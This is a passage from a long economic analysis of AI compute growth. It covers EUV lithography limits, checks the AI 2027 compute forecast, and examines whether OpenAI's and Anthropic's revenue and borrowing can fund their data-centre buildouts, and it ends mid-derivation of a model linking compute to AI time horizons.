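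The table below starts with 275 machines, the midpoint of Patel's estimate of how many already exist, and keeps ASML's output at 110 a year after 2028. Chips take months to make and install, so each row uses the number of machines at the start of the year. The last two columns use Patel's August forecasts of how much capacity the world will add.

| Year | EUV machines at start of year | Most AI capacity they could make | Patel's forecast of additions | Share of machines this needs |
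| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 275 | 79 GW | 30 GW | 38% |
| 2027 | 340 | 97 GW | 50 GW | 51% |
| 2028 | 425 | 121 GW | 70 GW | 58% |
| 2029 | 535 | 153 GW | about 100 GW | 65% |
| 2030 | 645 | 184 GW | not given | not calculated |
| 2031 | 755 | 216 GW | not given | not calculated |

Until 2029, AI can grow faster than the number of machines by using a larger share of them. That share can't go much above two-thirds unless makers of phones, computers and ordinary servers largely stop using advanced chips. If it stays at two-thirds, the world can add about 123 GW of AI computing power in 2030 and only 17% more than that in 2031.

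Faster expansion at ASML after 2028 would hardly change the maximum for 2030, because most of the machines in use that year will have been built by the end of 2028. If ASML raised output by another 30% in 2029, to 143 machines, the maximum would rise from 184 to 194 GW.

The conversion rate matters much more. Tom's Hardware gives the current machine's rated speed as 230 wafers an hour, three times what Patel assumes. Factories don't reach the rated speed, because many layers need more light than the standard test uses and machines spend time waiting for wafers. Older machines are also slower. *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) quotes Fouquet as saying that ASML's customers ask for more machines "every single day". They probably wouldn't if the machines they have could do three times as much work. Still, an average of 150 wafers an hour would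 double every maximum in the table.

The figure of 55,000 wafers may also be too high. The largest die a machine can print measures 26 by 33 millimetres, and about 60 fit on a wafer. A gigawatt of GB200 racks contains 730,000 to 930,000 dies, which would take 12,000 to 16,000 wafers if every die worked. CPUs, networking chips and defective dies add to this, but they seem unlikely to add another 40,000 wafers. If 30,000 were enough, the maximum would rise by a third. Both doubts suggest a higher maximum, so 184 GW is probably a cautious estimate of how much computing power the machines could support.

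### What this leaves for each company

A company's limit depends on its share of the new chips. Nesov's expected path for a leading company would give it about a tenth of world capacity. Patel thinks OpenAI will have access to a quarter of the Blackwell chips deployed in 2026. The next table applies both shares to 2030.

| AI's share of EUV machines | World adds in 2030 | Company with 10% adds | Company with 25% adds |
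| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-thirds | 123 GW | 12 GW | 31 GW |
| All | 184 GW | 18 GW | 46 GW |

Nesov's figure for 2030 is 12 GW of added capacity, so lithography would not stop a company growing at that rate. Sam Altman wants OpenAI to add a gigawatt a week, or 52 GW a year. Patel thinks the supply of machines allows this, since it is about a quarter of his figure of 200 GW. But if AI gets only two-thirds of the machines, OpenAI would need 42% of all new AI chips.

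Lithography rules out the fastest projection. If two labs each had 54 GW at the end of 2028 and tripled again in 2029, they would need 216 GW of new chips that year, but lithography machines could make at most 153 GW. Even at twice Patel's printing speed, the two labs would need about 70% of the machines' maximum output.

### How the AI 2027 forecast has done

In *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, Romeo Dean predicted the world's computing power from the supply of chips. He expected it to grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. He got this rate by multiplying growth in chip efficiency by growth in chip output, as in romeo's reply to Nesov.

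| End of | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold; 12 to 16 million running |
| 2026 | 40 million H100e | 50 to 60 million, if the total grows 2.5 to 3 times |
| 2027 | 100 million H100e | no estimate |

Dean's forecast for 2025 was very good. It was 10% below the number of chips sold and somewhat above the number running. He was counting chips available for use, which is closer to the number running. His forecast for 2026 now looks too low. If the total keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 to 3 each year, the world will have bought 100 million H100e between June and October 2027, a few months before his date.

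Dean underestimated power by more. He expected AI data centres to draw 15 GW at the end of 2025 and 29 GW a year later. The chips running at the end of 2025 drew up to 23 GW, and Patel expects another 30 GW during 2026. Dean did better on the leading company, which he expected to use around 10 GW by December 2027, close to OpenAI's internal forecast.

Wafers ran short at least a year earlier than Dean expected, even though total chip output was higher than he had forecast. He thought packaging and HBM would limit output until 2027, with AI using no more than about 40% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre capacity by then. But Patel says that when Google asked TSMC for more wafers in late 2025, TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026.

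He predicted that after 2027, wafer supply would slow the growth in chip area from 65% a year to around 25%. That prediction is still untested, but under ASML's plans the number of EUV machines would grow by 21% to 26% a year from 2027 to 2029, so two fairly independent methods give nearly the same rate.

### Ways around the limit

AI companies are already outbidding the makers of phones and computers for memory. An iPhone's 12 gigabytes of memory used to cost Apple about $50 and now cost about $150. SemiAnalysis expects worldwide phone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. The decline frees less memory than it might seem, because most of the lost sales are of cheap phones with little memory.

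TSMC also considers more than price when it allocates wafers. According to Patel, it would rather use them for Amazon's ordinary processors than for Amazon's AI chips, because it considers demand for processors more stable. Outbidding other buyers will help AI companies most between now and 2029, because after that AI chips will already take up most of the advanced capacity.

A second reply is that the AI industry earns enough to pay for many more factories. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calls this a "fab capex overhang" (a fab is a chip factory). TSMC invested $150 billion over five years, and Nvidia earned about $100 billion using roughly a fifth of TSMC's capacity. Nvidia's revenue in one year almost equalled what the five largest chip-equipment makers had spent on research and capital projects in 25 years.

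Lithography machines are even cheaper relative to what depends on them. The 3.5 machines needed for a gigawatt of data centres cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centres cost $50 billion. AI companies could pay double for the machines and add only 2.4% to the cost of their data centres.

So money could remove the limit eventually, but probably not before 2029 or 2030. A factory ordered at the end of 2026 would open in 2029 at the earliest, and the first phase of ASML's new campus opens the same year. Patel thinks ASML's suppliers would hold it back even if it tried to expand faster. But Fouquet told investors in October that the suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the limiting factor, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). ASML is considering adding perhaps a dozen machines to the 110 planned for 2028, which makes Fouquet's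 claim believable for small increases but doesn't show that ASML could double its output.

Chip-makers can also get more from the machines and wafers they have. ASML's next EUV model, due in early 2027, prints 13% more wafers an hour, and upgrades to installed machines add capacity without a new factory. Running chips at twice the power per square millimetre might yield 20% more work from each wafer, but it needs more elaborate cooling. A larger gain could come from 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically and would need far fewer EUV passes per bit. Memory makers plan to introduce it at the end of the decade or slightly later, and would have to refit their factories first.

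Better chip designs won't raise the limit in gigawatts much, but they will provide more computing power per gigawatt. Nesov guesses that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Feynman chips will provide 3.2 million H100e. If those chips need as many wafers per gigawatt as Rubin does, 123 GW would provide about 390 million H100e, roughly 20 times the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. So even with a lithography limit, companies could add a very large amount of computing power in 2030, but their additions couldn't keep tripling or quadrupling every year after that.

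Older factories could add some computing power. Dwarkesh Patel suggested making modern AI chips on 7-nanometre lines, since the A100 from that generation does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as a Blackwell chip. Dylan Patel replied that the real gap is much wider because large models run across many chips, and weaker chips lose more time passing data to one another. On two Chinese models, Blackwell runs up to 20 times faster than Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, although TSMC makes both with nearly the same process. Dylan Patel thinks companies might use old lines if they become desperate for compute, but they would first need to design new chips, which takes more than a year.

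New manufacturers would ease the limit on factories but not the limit on lithography, because they would buy the same machines as existing manufacturers. Intel has started using High-NA EUV, ASML's newest and most precise type of machine, to make some of its computer processors in volume (ASML, *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, 2026). Samsung plans to use it for memory in 2028, and TSMC plans to start using it by 2030 or 2031. Elon Musk wants to build a factory that makes a million wafers a month, more than any existing factory. Patel expects him to build the clean room in a year or two but to take much longer to learn how to make advanced chips in it.

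China is the only likely source of competing lithography machines. Patel expects it to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many of them. ASML took five to seven years to get from that stage to mass production, so Chinese machines probably won't affect world supply much before the mid-2030s. Other companies are trying to produce EUV light with particle accelerators, but Patel thinks a simple, easily scaled alternative is very unlikely by 2030.

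### What suppliers say about the years to 2030

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, recently said that supply meets only about 70% of demand, according to 鲍 and 张. Fouquet said in October that ASML's largest customers expect demand for their chips to exceed supply until at least 2028. These companies gain when buyers believe that chips are scarce, but they also believe it enough to spend heavily on new capacity. The analyst LaPedus quotes expects TSMC's capital spending to be $56 to $60 billion in 2026, $80 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2028. TSMC is adding 3-nanometre capacity in Taiwan and Arizona, may add some in Japan, and is converting older lines.

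The memory makers' new factories will open over several years. SK Hynix plans to start production at its first factory in Yongin, South Korea, in October 2027, and Samsung's first factory there is due to open in 2029. Both companies declined to tell The Korea Times whether they had ordered equipment for these factories. Equipment takes 18 months to two years to arrive, so Samsung still has time to order for 2029, but SK Hynix must already have placed most of its orders for 2027.

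Few firm plans extend beyond 2028. Some customers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030, but ASML is holding off while it checks whether the customers will be ready for them and whether it can supply them. It now asks for large down payments and will update its long-term outlook in June 2027. Delaying orders could keep supply low in 2030, because ASML and its suppliers need orders years ahead to justify expanding.

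### What losing Taiwan's factories would do

All of these projections assume that TSMC's factories in Taiwan keep working. Patel estimates that if a war destroyed them, Intel and Samsung could supply chips for only 10 to 20 GW a year. This is a rough guess made in conversation, and it may be slightly low because it leaves out TSMC's factories in Arizona. By Patel's forecasts, the world will have about 173 GW at the end of 2028 and add nearly 60% to that in 2029, whereas 10 to 20 GW would add only 6% to 12%.

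Flying TSMC's engineers out would preserve their knowledge but not the factories. Moving a single EUV machine takes several planes, and chip-making machines contain chips from Taiwan. Rebuilding elsewhere would take many years, and Patel expects the world economy to shrink in the meantime.

A blockade or an embargo that left the factories intact would do less lasting damage. If it stopped shipments for six months in 2029, it would delay about 50 GW of new capacity. HBM from South Korea would pile up with no chips to attach it to. The factories also depend on imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts, so a long blockade would stop production as well as shipments.

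Existing data centres would keep running in either case, so the companies that already had the most chips would keep their lead. But those chips would eventually wear out. If AI chips last five years, the 30 GW of chips installed in 2026 would need replacing in 2031, and the remaining factories could make only a third to two-thirds of that.

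## Whether revenue and borrowing can pay for each projection

Anthropic could pay for its contracted compute if its revenue grew by a third to three-quarters a year until the end of 2028, much more slowly than it is growing now. To do the same, OpenAI would have to more than double its revenue every year, but its revenue was flat from the end of September to the end of November. To meet the fastest projections, each company would need close to a trillion dollars in yearly revenue by the end of 2028, or investors willing to cover the difference.

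### One company's compute under each view

The projections differ by less than a factor of two until the end of 2027, then diverge quickly. The table gives one leading company's power capacity in gigawatts at the end of each year. Figures in italics are our calculations, which extend a source's projection beyond its last year or convert it into gigawatts.

| View | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
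| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute triples every year | 6 | 18 | 54 | *486* | *118,000* |
| Two labs reach half of world capacity | 5.5 | 17 | 43 | *99* | *330* |
| Chip factories set the limit | 5.5 | *18* | *36* | *91* | *320* |
| Spending levels off (Nesov's 2026 path) | 3.5 | 10 | 17 | 40 | *100–240* |
| Building takes longer | 5.5 | *10* | *16* | *35* | *180* |
| OpenAI's known contracts | 5.5 | 12 | 16 | 21 | *37* |

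The first row would reach about 35 times the world's average electricity use by 2035, so tripling has to end well before then.

The projections in the second and third rows end up close together because both depend on the same factories. In the second, each lab keeps a quarter of the world's capacity after 2028. In the third, a company gets a quarter of each year's new chips starting in 2027. Both assume that AI uses no more than two-thirds of the world's EUV machines and that ASML keeps making 110 a year.

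Nesov's path reaches 100 GW in 2035 if the company keeps adding 12 GW a year, or about 240 GW if it keeps growing at its 2030 rate. He expects growth to slow further, so the lower figure fits his view better. In the row for longer lead times, a company with 5.5 GW grows at the rates implied by Edelman and Ho's argument. The projection based on OpenAI's contracts grows slowest because OpenAI has signed few deals for the 2030s.

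### What a gigawatt costs and what it has to earn

A gigawatt costs about $50 billion to build. That figure may be low, because Dylan Patel's estimate of $40 to $50 billion in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* covers only servers and networking.

Nesov's 2025 example implies a rent of about $9 billion per gigawatt a year. At today's costs, that is too little for most builders, because repaying $50 billion per gigawatt over five years at 8% interest takes $12.5 billion a year, before electricity and staff. Rents in recent contracts for Nvidia's Rubin chips are closer to $16 billion, according to 22V Research (2026).

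Anthropic pays far more for Colossus 1. PitchBook (2026) puts the price at $1.25 billion a month for more than 300 MW, or up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. The true price per gigawatt is lower because, according to Epoch AI, the fee also covers part of Colossus 2.

Revenue has to cover salaries, sales and other costs as well as compute, and Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much is needed. In the second quarter of 2026, compute took 48% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), and the company made an operating profit of almost $1 billion. The nine-month figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) imply that compute cost $9.8 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, and Anthropic made a small operating loss. It would therefore break even with compute at about 55% of revenue,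 which means it needs about $1.80 of revenue for each dollar it spends on compute.

| Rental price | Rent per GW per year | Revenue needed per GW per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nesov's 2025 example | $9 billion | $16 billion |
| Recent Rubin contracts | $16 billion | $29 billion |
| Colossus 1, at most | $50 billion | $90 billion |

Anthropic's latest revenue works out to about $21 billion a year per gigawatt if it has 3.9 GW at the end of 2026. OpenAI's works out to about $9 billion per gigawatt if it has 5.5 GW then, which would barely cover the cheapest rent.

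The next table shows the rent and the break-even revenue for each path at the end of 2028. The rent is the yearly rate for all the capacity the company has by then.

| Path | Cost to build 2028 additions | Rent at $9 billion per GW | Revenue needed | Rent at $50 billion per GW | Revenue needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tripling | $1.8 trillion | $490 billion | $870 billion | $2.7 trillion | $4.9 trillion |
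| Half of world capacity | $1.3 trillion | $390 billion | $700 billion | $2.2 trillion | $3.9 trillion |
| Chip-factory limit | $900 billion | $320 billion | $580 billion | $1.8 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Nesov's 2026 path | $350 billion | $150 billion | $280 billion | $850 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Longer lead times | $300 billion | $140 billion | $260 billion | $800 billion | $1.4 trillion |
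| OpenAI's contracts | $200 billion | $140 billion | $260 billion | $800 billion | $1.4 trillion |

No company could pay the Colossus price for all of its computing power. Anthropic can afford it for a few hundred megawatts because the rest of its compute is cheaper and the extra capacity lets it serve customers it would otherwise turn away.

### What the companies earn now

The newest figures vary in reliability. No annual audit covers any of them yet.

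| Figure | Amount | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's third-quarter revenue | $16.96 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's run rate, 31 October | $81 billion | Company filing |
| OpenAI's run rate, end of September | Close to $50 billion | Its finance chief, in an interview |
| OpenAI's run rate, end of November | About $50 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's third-quarter revenue | $10 billion | Press reports on an investor presentation |
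| OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss | $10.9 or $13.5 billion | Conflicting press reports |

Anthropic's run rate comes from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI is nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter. The lower estimate of OpenAI's loss comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and the higher one from the *Financial Times*, as cited in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

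The two companies count revenue differently. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) points out that Anthropic books everything cloud companies sell on its behalf, while OpenAI books only its own share of some such sales. This probably explains why reports in late September put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a repost of a hostile market commentary, says the extra $20 billion was partners' gross revenue. Anthropic would still have about $66 billion after subtracting all its sales and marketing costs, which were 19% of revenue in the first half of the year.

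### How fast revenue would have to grow

This table gives the yearly revenue growth each path needs from now through 2028. The lower figures are based on rent of $9 billion per gigawatt and the higher ones on $16 billion.

| Path | Revenue needed | From Anthropic's $81 billion | From OpenAI's $50 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tripling | $870 billion–$1.6 trillion | 3.0–3.9 times | 4.0–5.2 times |
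| Half of world capacity | $700 billion–$1.2 trillion | 2.7–3.5 times | 3.5–4.7 times |
| Chip-factory limit | $580 billion–$1.0 trillion | 2.5–3.2 times | 3.3–4.3 times |
| Nesov's 2026 path | $280–490 billion | 1.8–2.3 times | 2.3–3.0 times |
| Longer lead times, or OpenAI's contracts | $260–460 billion | 1.7–2.2 times | 2.2–2.9 times |
| Anthropic's contracts | $150–270 billion | 1.3–1.8 times | not applicable |

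Anthropic's revenue is growing faster than any of these paths requires. It rose by 47% in the third quarter, a rate that would multiply it by 4.7 over a year. Growth had slowed sharply from 144% in the second quarter, but it didn't slow again in October, when the run rate rose by 14%.

Still, that pace looks unlikely to last two more years. Large customers such as Meta and Microsoft are pushing their staff towards in-house alternatives, and many companies now limit what their engineers spend on AI. Anthropic's compute costs are also rising faster than its sales. For each dollar it spent on compute, Anthropic took in $2.08 in sales in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), but only about $1.73 in the third.

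Part of the reason is that Anthropic rents expensive compute at short notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts this spending at $5.0 billion for the quarter, apparently the third, which would be about half of Anthropic's compute bill. The average price should fall as cheaper long-term capacity opens.

Because of this growth, part of the argument that spending must level off by 2029 no longer holds. Anthropic's revenue grew from $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months and will probably pass $100 billion, Nesov's 2025 estimate for a moderately useful AI product, around the start of 2027. A company with that much revenue can pay for far more compute than the original argument allowed for.

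Spending is still limited, though the limit is now several times higher. Even Nesov's slower 2026 path requires one company to earn $650 billion to $1.2 trillion a year by the end of 2030. Anthropic would reach that range if its revenue grew 1.6 to 1.9 times a year for four years. That is possible, but few products have earned so much, and OpenAI, Google and the makers of free models are competing for the same customers.

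### OpenAI's cash burn

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which cites The Information. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the 2026 figure is about 80% higher than an earlier projection, which implies that the earlier projection was about $25 billion. In September 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion through 2029. The company now expects to burn nearly three-quarters of that amount in two years. If it then kept burning $40 billion a year, the total for 2026 to 2030 would be $205 billion.

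The forecast for 2027 depends on OpenAI's revenue tripling, from about $35 billion to $105 billion. Revenue plus the expected cash burn gives total spending of roughly $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. Compute takes about $50 billion of the 2026 spending. The same share in 2027 would be about $90 billion, enough to rent an average of 7 to 10 GW at $9 to $13 billion per gigawatt per year. OpenAI would need an average of about 9 GW to grow from 5.5 to 12 GW during the year, which is within that range, so the plan is at least consistent.

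OpenAI has little room for revenue to fall short. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and the company didn't cut spending, it would burn $75 billion instead of $40 billion.

New investors would have to provide that money. Freedom Bunker says OpenAI has cut its current funding round by $10 billion, lowered its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion and still not closed the round. The company plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. After a weak year, it would be more likely to slow its purchases of compute than to raise more money, since most of its large sites haven't opened yet.

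Anthropic has much more in reserve. Its share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That money and the $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit lines it had at the end of September would cover the obligations due over the following year about three times over, even with no revenue. The same total would cover only about half of what Anthropic has to pay by the end of 2030.

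### Where the rest of the money comes from

Record share sales by Anthropic and SpaceX raised about $156 billion in one year, including $75 billion from SpaceX's sale in June. Worldwide AI capital spending in 2026 is around $1 trillion, so most of the money has to come from other sources.

Until recently, the hyperscalers funded their capital spending from profits. By May 2026, that spending was taking most of their operating profits, according to Epoch AI. In August, Dylan Patel said Google, Amazon and Meta were borrowing to keep spending and Microsoft would soon do the same. SemiAnalysis expects about $11 trillion of capital spending from 2024 to 2029, with some $6 trillion from cash flow and $5 trillion from debt.

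Interest on $5 trillion at 6% would be $300 billion a year, more than twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic today. Patel guesses that heavy borrowing could raise Meta's interest rate from 5 or 6% to 8%. If other borrowers also paid 8%, the total would be $400 billion a year. AI companies might accept higher rates because they expect high returns, but governments, banks and home buyers would also pay more to borrow. Dwarkesh Patel worries that heavily indebted countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria would default. Political pressure to restrict data centres could therefore grow even if AI companies were doing well.

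Smaller cloud companies already depend on borrowing. Oracle's operations brought in roughly $32 billion, but it spent $55.7 billion on capital projects, leaving it $23.7 billion short. 鲍 and 张 label these figures quarterly, but they almost certainly cover the whole financial year to May 2026, because Oracle expects net capital spending of about $70 billion in the next full year. Oracle plans to raise around $40 billion from lenders and shareholders.

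CoreWeave's free cash flow was minus $5.7 billion in the second quarter. It had about $104 billion of signed orders and aims to have more than 8 GW running by 2030. Building 8 GW from scratch would cost about $400 billion, so CoreWeave will need many more customers or much more debt.

Suppliers are now lending to their own customers. Broadcom could provide Anthropic with up to $42 billion, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion, according to UA.News. Broadcom would lend through convertible notes, which it could exchange for shares. Anthropic can use the notes to pay its quarterly rent on equipment, so Broadcom would in effect lend Anthropic the money to pay for Broadcom's chips. The interest rate is 9%, or 13% if Anthropic misses its revenue targets.

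### How one company's missed payments would spread

UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which four financial firms are funding a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the lessor sells the equipment for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom covers the shortfall below that 72.5%.

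Suppose the debt is $60 billion and the used chips sell for $20 billion. Broadcom would pay the lenders $23.5 billion to bring their total recovery to $43.5 billion, and they would lose the other $16.5 billion. Broadcom would also lose one of its largest customers, and its own notes and shares in Anthropic would lose value. The guarantee costs Broadcom most when chip prices fall, and Anthropic's failure would lower those prices by putting many chips on the market. The chips are TPUs, which fewer companies know how to use than Nvidia's chips, so they would be harder to lease again.

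A default by OpenAI would hurt Oracle most. At rents of $9 to $13 billion per gigawatt a year, the 6 GW in the two companies' agreements would bring Oracle $54 to $78 billion a year. Its entire cloud infrastructure business earns about $23 billion a year. If OpenAI paid for only half the capacity, Oracle would lose $27 to $39 billion of expected yearly revenue but still owe its lenders. It would probably cut orders from Nvidia and rent the unused capacity to others at a discount.

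Those discounts would also hurt other companies, including some that had never dealt with OpenAI. CoreWeave and similar firms would earn less when they renewed contracts, and their chips would be worth less as security for loans. Banks would then lend less for new sites, so Anthropic could find it harder to expand even if its own sales were healthy. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School told *Fortune* that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

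A default would do less damage while most of the capacity is unbuilt, because suppliers can stop construction and Anthropic owes many of its payments only after delivery. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, about a quarter of the total, as conditional or terminable. A default would do the most damage around 2028 or 2029, when suppliers will have borrowed for the large sites and the biggest payments will be due.

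### The case that this is a bubble

The best-known sceptical comparison of AI spending and revenue is *The Hater's Guide to the AI Bubble* (2025), by the technology writer Ed Zitron. He calculated that large technology companies would spend about $560 billion on AI in 2024 and 2025 and earn about $35 billion from it, or $16 spent for every dollar of revenue. He concluded that AI couldn't repay the investment.

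Revenue has since grown faster than that argument implied. OpenAI and Anthropic together will probably earn about $90 billion in revenue in 2026, compared with roughly $1 trillion of capital spending, or about $11 of spending for every dollar of revenue. This ratio is lower than the earlier one, but the two cover different companies, so the improvement is only approximate. The gap between spending and revenue has widened from around $525 billion over two years to over $900 billion in one year.

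Anthropic no longer loses money on each customer, though sceptics have often argued that AI companies do. It keeps about 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of running its models, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing as well. It loses money overall because of research and training. If it stopped these, customers would leave for a competitor with better models, so sceptics are right to count some research spending as a cost of keeping its present revenue. But a company short of money could cut research a long way before it had to stop serving customers.

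OpenAI's recent results give the sceptics better evidence. Freedom Bunker points out that OpenAI's run rate must average more than twice November's for it to earn $105 billion in 2027. Data from the model marketplace OpenRouter show that OpenAI's share of business spending relative to Anthropic's rose to nearly 60% after GPT-6 came out and has since fallen to the mid-30s. Anthropic has presumably gained some of that lost revenue, so a poor quarter for OpenAI doesn't necessarily mean weak demand for AI.

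### What chip rents show

Sceptics also point to falling rents for chips. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus of servers. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) recounts that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's best chips had fallen by 30 to 40% in a few weeks. At one trading event for chip contracts, 59% of participants were sellers and 23% were buyers, according to NOWnews. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before 2008, said that if the reports were true, the fall had only begun.

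SpaceX has also cut the rent for small groups of Blackwell chips, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. It is looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200 chips because Anthropic reportedly won't renew its lease on them, according to Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

The strongest reply is that rents had risen a great deal before they fell. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that customers renewing multi-year leases on old Hopper chips were paying up to twice the original price. Rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its introduction (Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026)). A 60% rise followed by a fall of 30 to 40% leaves the price between 4% below and 12% above its starting point. Kress has an interest in reporting high rents, but SpaceX's reduced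 prices support her claim. At $10 to $12 an hour, a gigawatt of Blackwell chips would still bring in over $40 billion a year, several times what most long contracts pay.

The fall came partly from a new American export order, which left chips in the United States that sellers had expected to ship elsewhere. Higher borrowing costs and a lack of finished data centres also reduced demand. An owner with no building ready for a server may sell it cheaply even when AI companies are short of compute, so a low price can reflect slow construction. Musk says rents for large training clusters are still rising, although he has such clusters to rent out.

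The lower prices make it less likely that SpaceX can finance its 2027 plans by charging several times the ordinary rent. They don't show that demand for AI has peaked, because they have lasted only a few weeks and follow a very high level. SpaceX and Anthropic can give notice on their first agreement from January 2027 and on the second from March, so it will soon be clear what those chips are worth without a shortage.

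Token prices could matter more than rents in the long run. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that their models read or write. Kress said token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May. After a drop that large, usage has to be about 2.5 times as high to keep revenue level. Anthropic's usage has grown by more than that so far, if its prices fell at a similar rate.

### The comparison with telecoms around 2000

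American telecoms companies invested roughly $500 billion in their networks between 1996 and 2001, much of it borrowed. Yearly spending peaked at a little over 1% of US output, then fell by about half within three years. AI capital spending in 2026 equals about 3% of US output, although companies are spending some of it abroad.

Telecoms suppliers also lent to their customers. Lucent, then the largest American maker of network equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans, close to a quarter of its yearly sales. When the customers failed, Lucent lost both the loans and the orders. Broadcom's guarantee to Anthropic's lenders, under which it might have to pay $43 billion, carries the same kind of risk.

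The AI buildout differs from the fibre boom mainly in how much of the capacity is used. Carriers laid fibre many years ahead of demand, and by 2002 only a few per cent of it was in use. AI companies use nearly all the chips they can get, and Anthropic says demand still exceeds its compute. That makes a sudden collapse in 2027 less likely, but suppliers are planning for demand several times higher in 2028 and 2029, and nobody knows whether that demand will exist.

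AI investment is riskier than investment in fibre in one respect, because idle chips lose their value much sooner. Unused fibre stayed useful for decades, so later internet companies could buy it cheaply and build on it. A chip that sits idle for five years is nearly worthless, though the buildings and power connections would last.

AI companies' compute would still grow each year after a crash as severe as the telecoms one. If the crash halved the 11 GW that Nesov's path adds in 2029, the company's capacity would grow by about a third instead of two-thirds. Surviving companies could also rent bankrupt suppliers' chips at low prices. Growth would slow more in the following years, because suppliers that had just lost money would hesitate to order new factories and power plants.

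### The figures to watch in 2027 and 2028

Revenue at the end of 2027 will be the best single test of each projection. OpenAI and Anthropic now have combined annualized revenue of about $131 billion. The thresholds below assume that both companies follow the same path, pay $9 billion in rent per gigawatt and break even. Higher rents would raise the thresholds.

| Figure | Supports two labs reaching half of world capacity | Supports Nesov's slower path |
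| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined run rate, end of 2027 | About $550 billion | About $320 billion |
| Combined run rate, end of 2028 | About $1.4 trillion | About $550 billion |
| Multi-year rent for new chips | $16 billion or more per GW a year | About $9–12 billion per GW a year |
| OpenAI's 2027 cash burn | Near $40 billion, with 12 GW running | Near $40 billion, with fewer than 10 GW running |

If Anthropic tripled its revenue and OpenAI doubled its own by the end of 2027, their combined revenue would be about $340 billion, just above the lower threshold. If combined revenue were well below $300 billion, even the slower path would rely on new investors, and spending could level off before 2029.

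Rents will give an earlier signal. If rents on long contracts for new chips fall below about $12 billion per gigawatt a year while construction still costs $50 billion, builders won't recover their costs within five years, and lenders will probably stop funding sites that don't already have a tenant. In that case, cloud companies' orders in 2027 will determine how much capacity opens in 2029.

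## How far AI progress depends on growing compute

A lasting slowdown in compute would probably slow AI progress almost in proportion, after a delay of a few years, unless AI systems take over most AI research first. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the most explicit argument for this. It measures progress by an AI system's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons on software tasks.

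In their model, if research and training compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so growing half as fast as quadrupling every year means doubling every year.

### From compute to time horizons

The model starts with two equations. One relates the horizon to training:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute in FLOP. A is the quality of the algorithms, measured by how much they multiply the effect of each FLOP. If A doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computation. F is the unknown function that turns effective compute, the product of A and C, into a time horizon.

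The other equation describes how algorithms improve:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress more experiments bring, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. The equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress is limited by experiments.

If experimental compute grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times the same rate. If experiments and training also keep constant shares of R&D compute, the two equations combine into one:

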